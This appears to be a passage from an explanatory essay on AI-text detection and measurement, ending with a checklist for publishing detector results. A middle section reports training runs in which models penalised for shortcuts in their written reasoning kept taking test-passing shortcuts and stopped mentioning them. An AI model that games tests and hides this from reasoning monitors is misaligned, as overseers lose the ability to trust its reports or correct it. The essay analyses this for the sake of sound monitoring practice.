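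An autotyper can produce a convincing typing history with almost no effort. A conversation about the essay is much harder to fake, since the surest way to prepare for one is to learn the material. A student who does that has gained something, even if a model wrote the essay. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) study when a tester can steer people towards real improvement in this way. No detector can do this, because a better score never changes who wrote the text. A university that cares mainly about learning can test students' understanding instead of authorship, but fifteen minutes with each of 1,000 students would take 250 hours of staff time.

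### A penalty on written reasoning

AI labs face a similar problem when they monitor their own models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that passes a program's tests without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

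Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. The penalty had turned useful evidence into a training target, which the model could meet by leaving things out. Google cited this result to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already advised against strong pressure of this kind in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), after a penalised model learned to hide its intention to cheat and kept cheating.

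The parallel with detectors is imperfect, because a model can really stop taking shortcuts, and penalizing them might make it do so. In both cases, though, developers need at least one measure that they never use in training. Ranganath and Ramesh, for example, kept two detectors out of StealthRL's rewards. Developers also have to avoid repeatedly using that measure to choose between versions of a model, since selection also tunes models to it, only more slowly.

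### What a published result should state

A statement such as "the detector is 99% accurate" leaves out most of what a reader needs. Anyone who publishes a detection result should give at least the following:

1. The date of the test. Vendors can replace a detector within days, as Pangram did twice with version 3.3.
2. The exact versions of the detector and of the models that wrote the texts. For eight of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, the choice of model affected the results more than any alteration to the text did.
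3. The false positive rate at the threshold used, with the number, kind and length of the human texts. With a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, RADAR flagged 61% of those cut to 50 words.
4. Whether anyone had trained against the test. This includes a model trained on the detector's scores, a detector trained on the test texts, and a developer who tried many versions and published the best.

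The first three are easy to provide, and Epoch AI gave all of them for its test of imitated writing. The fourth is harder because outsiders rarely know what a lab or detector company used in training. A publisher who doesn't know should write "unknown", since readers may otherwise assume the answer is no.
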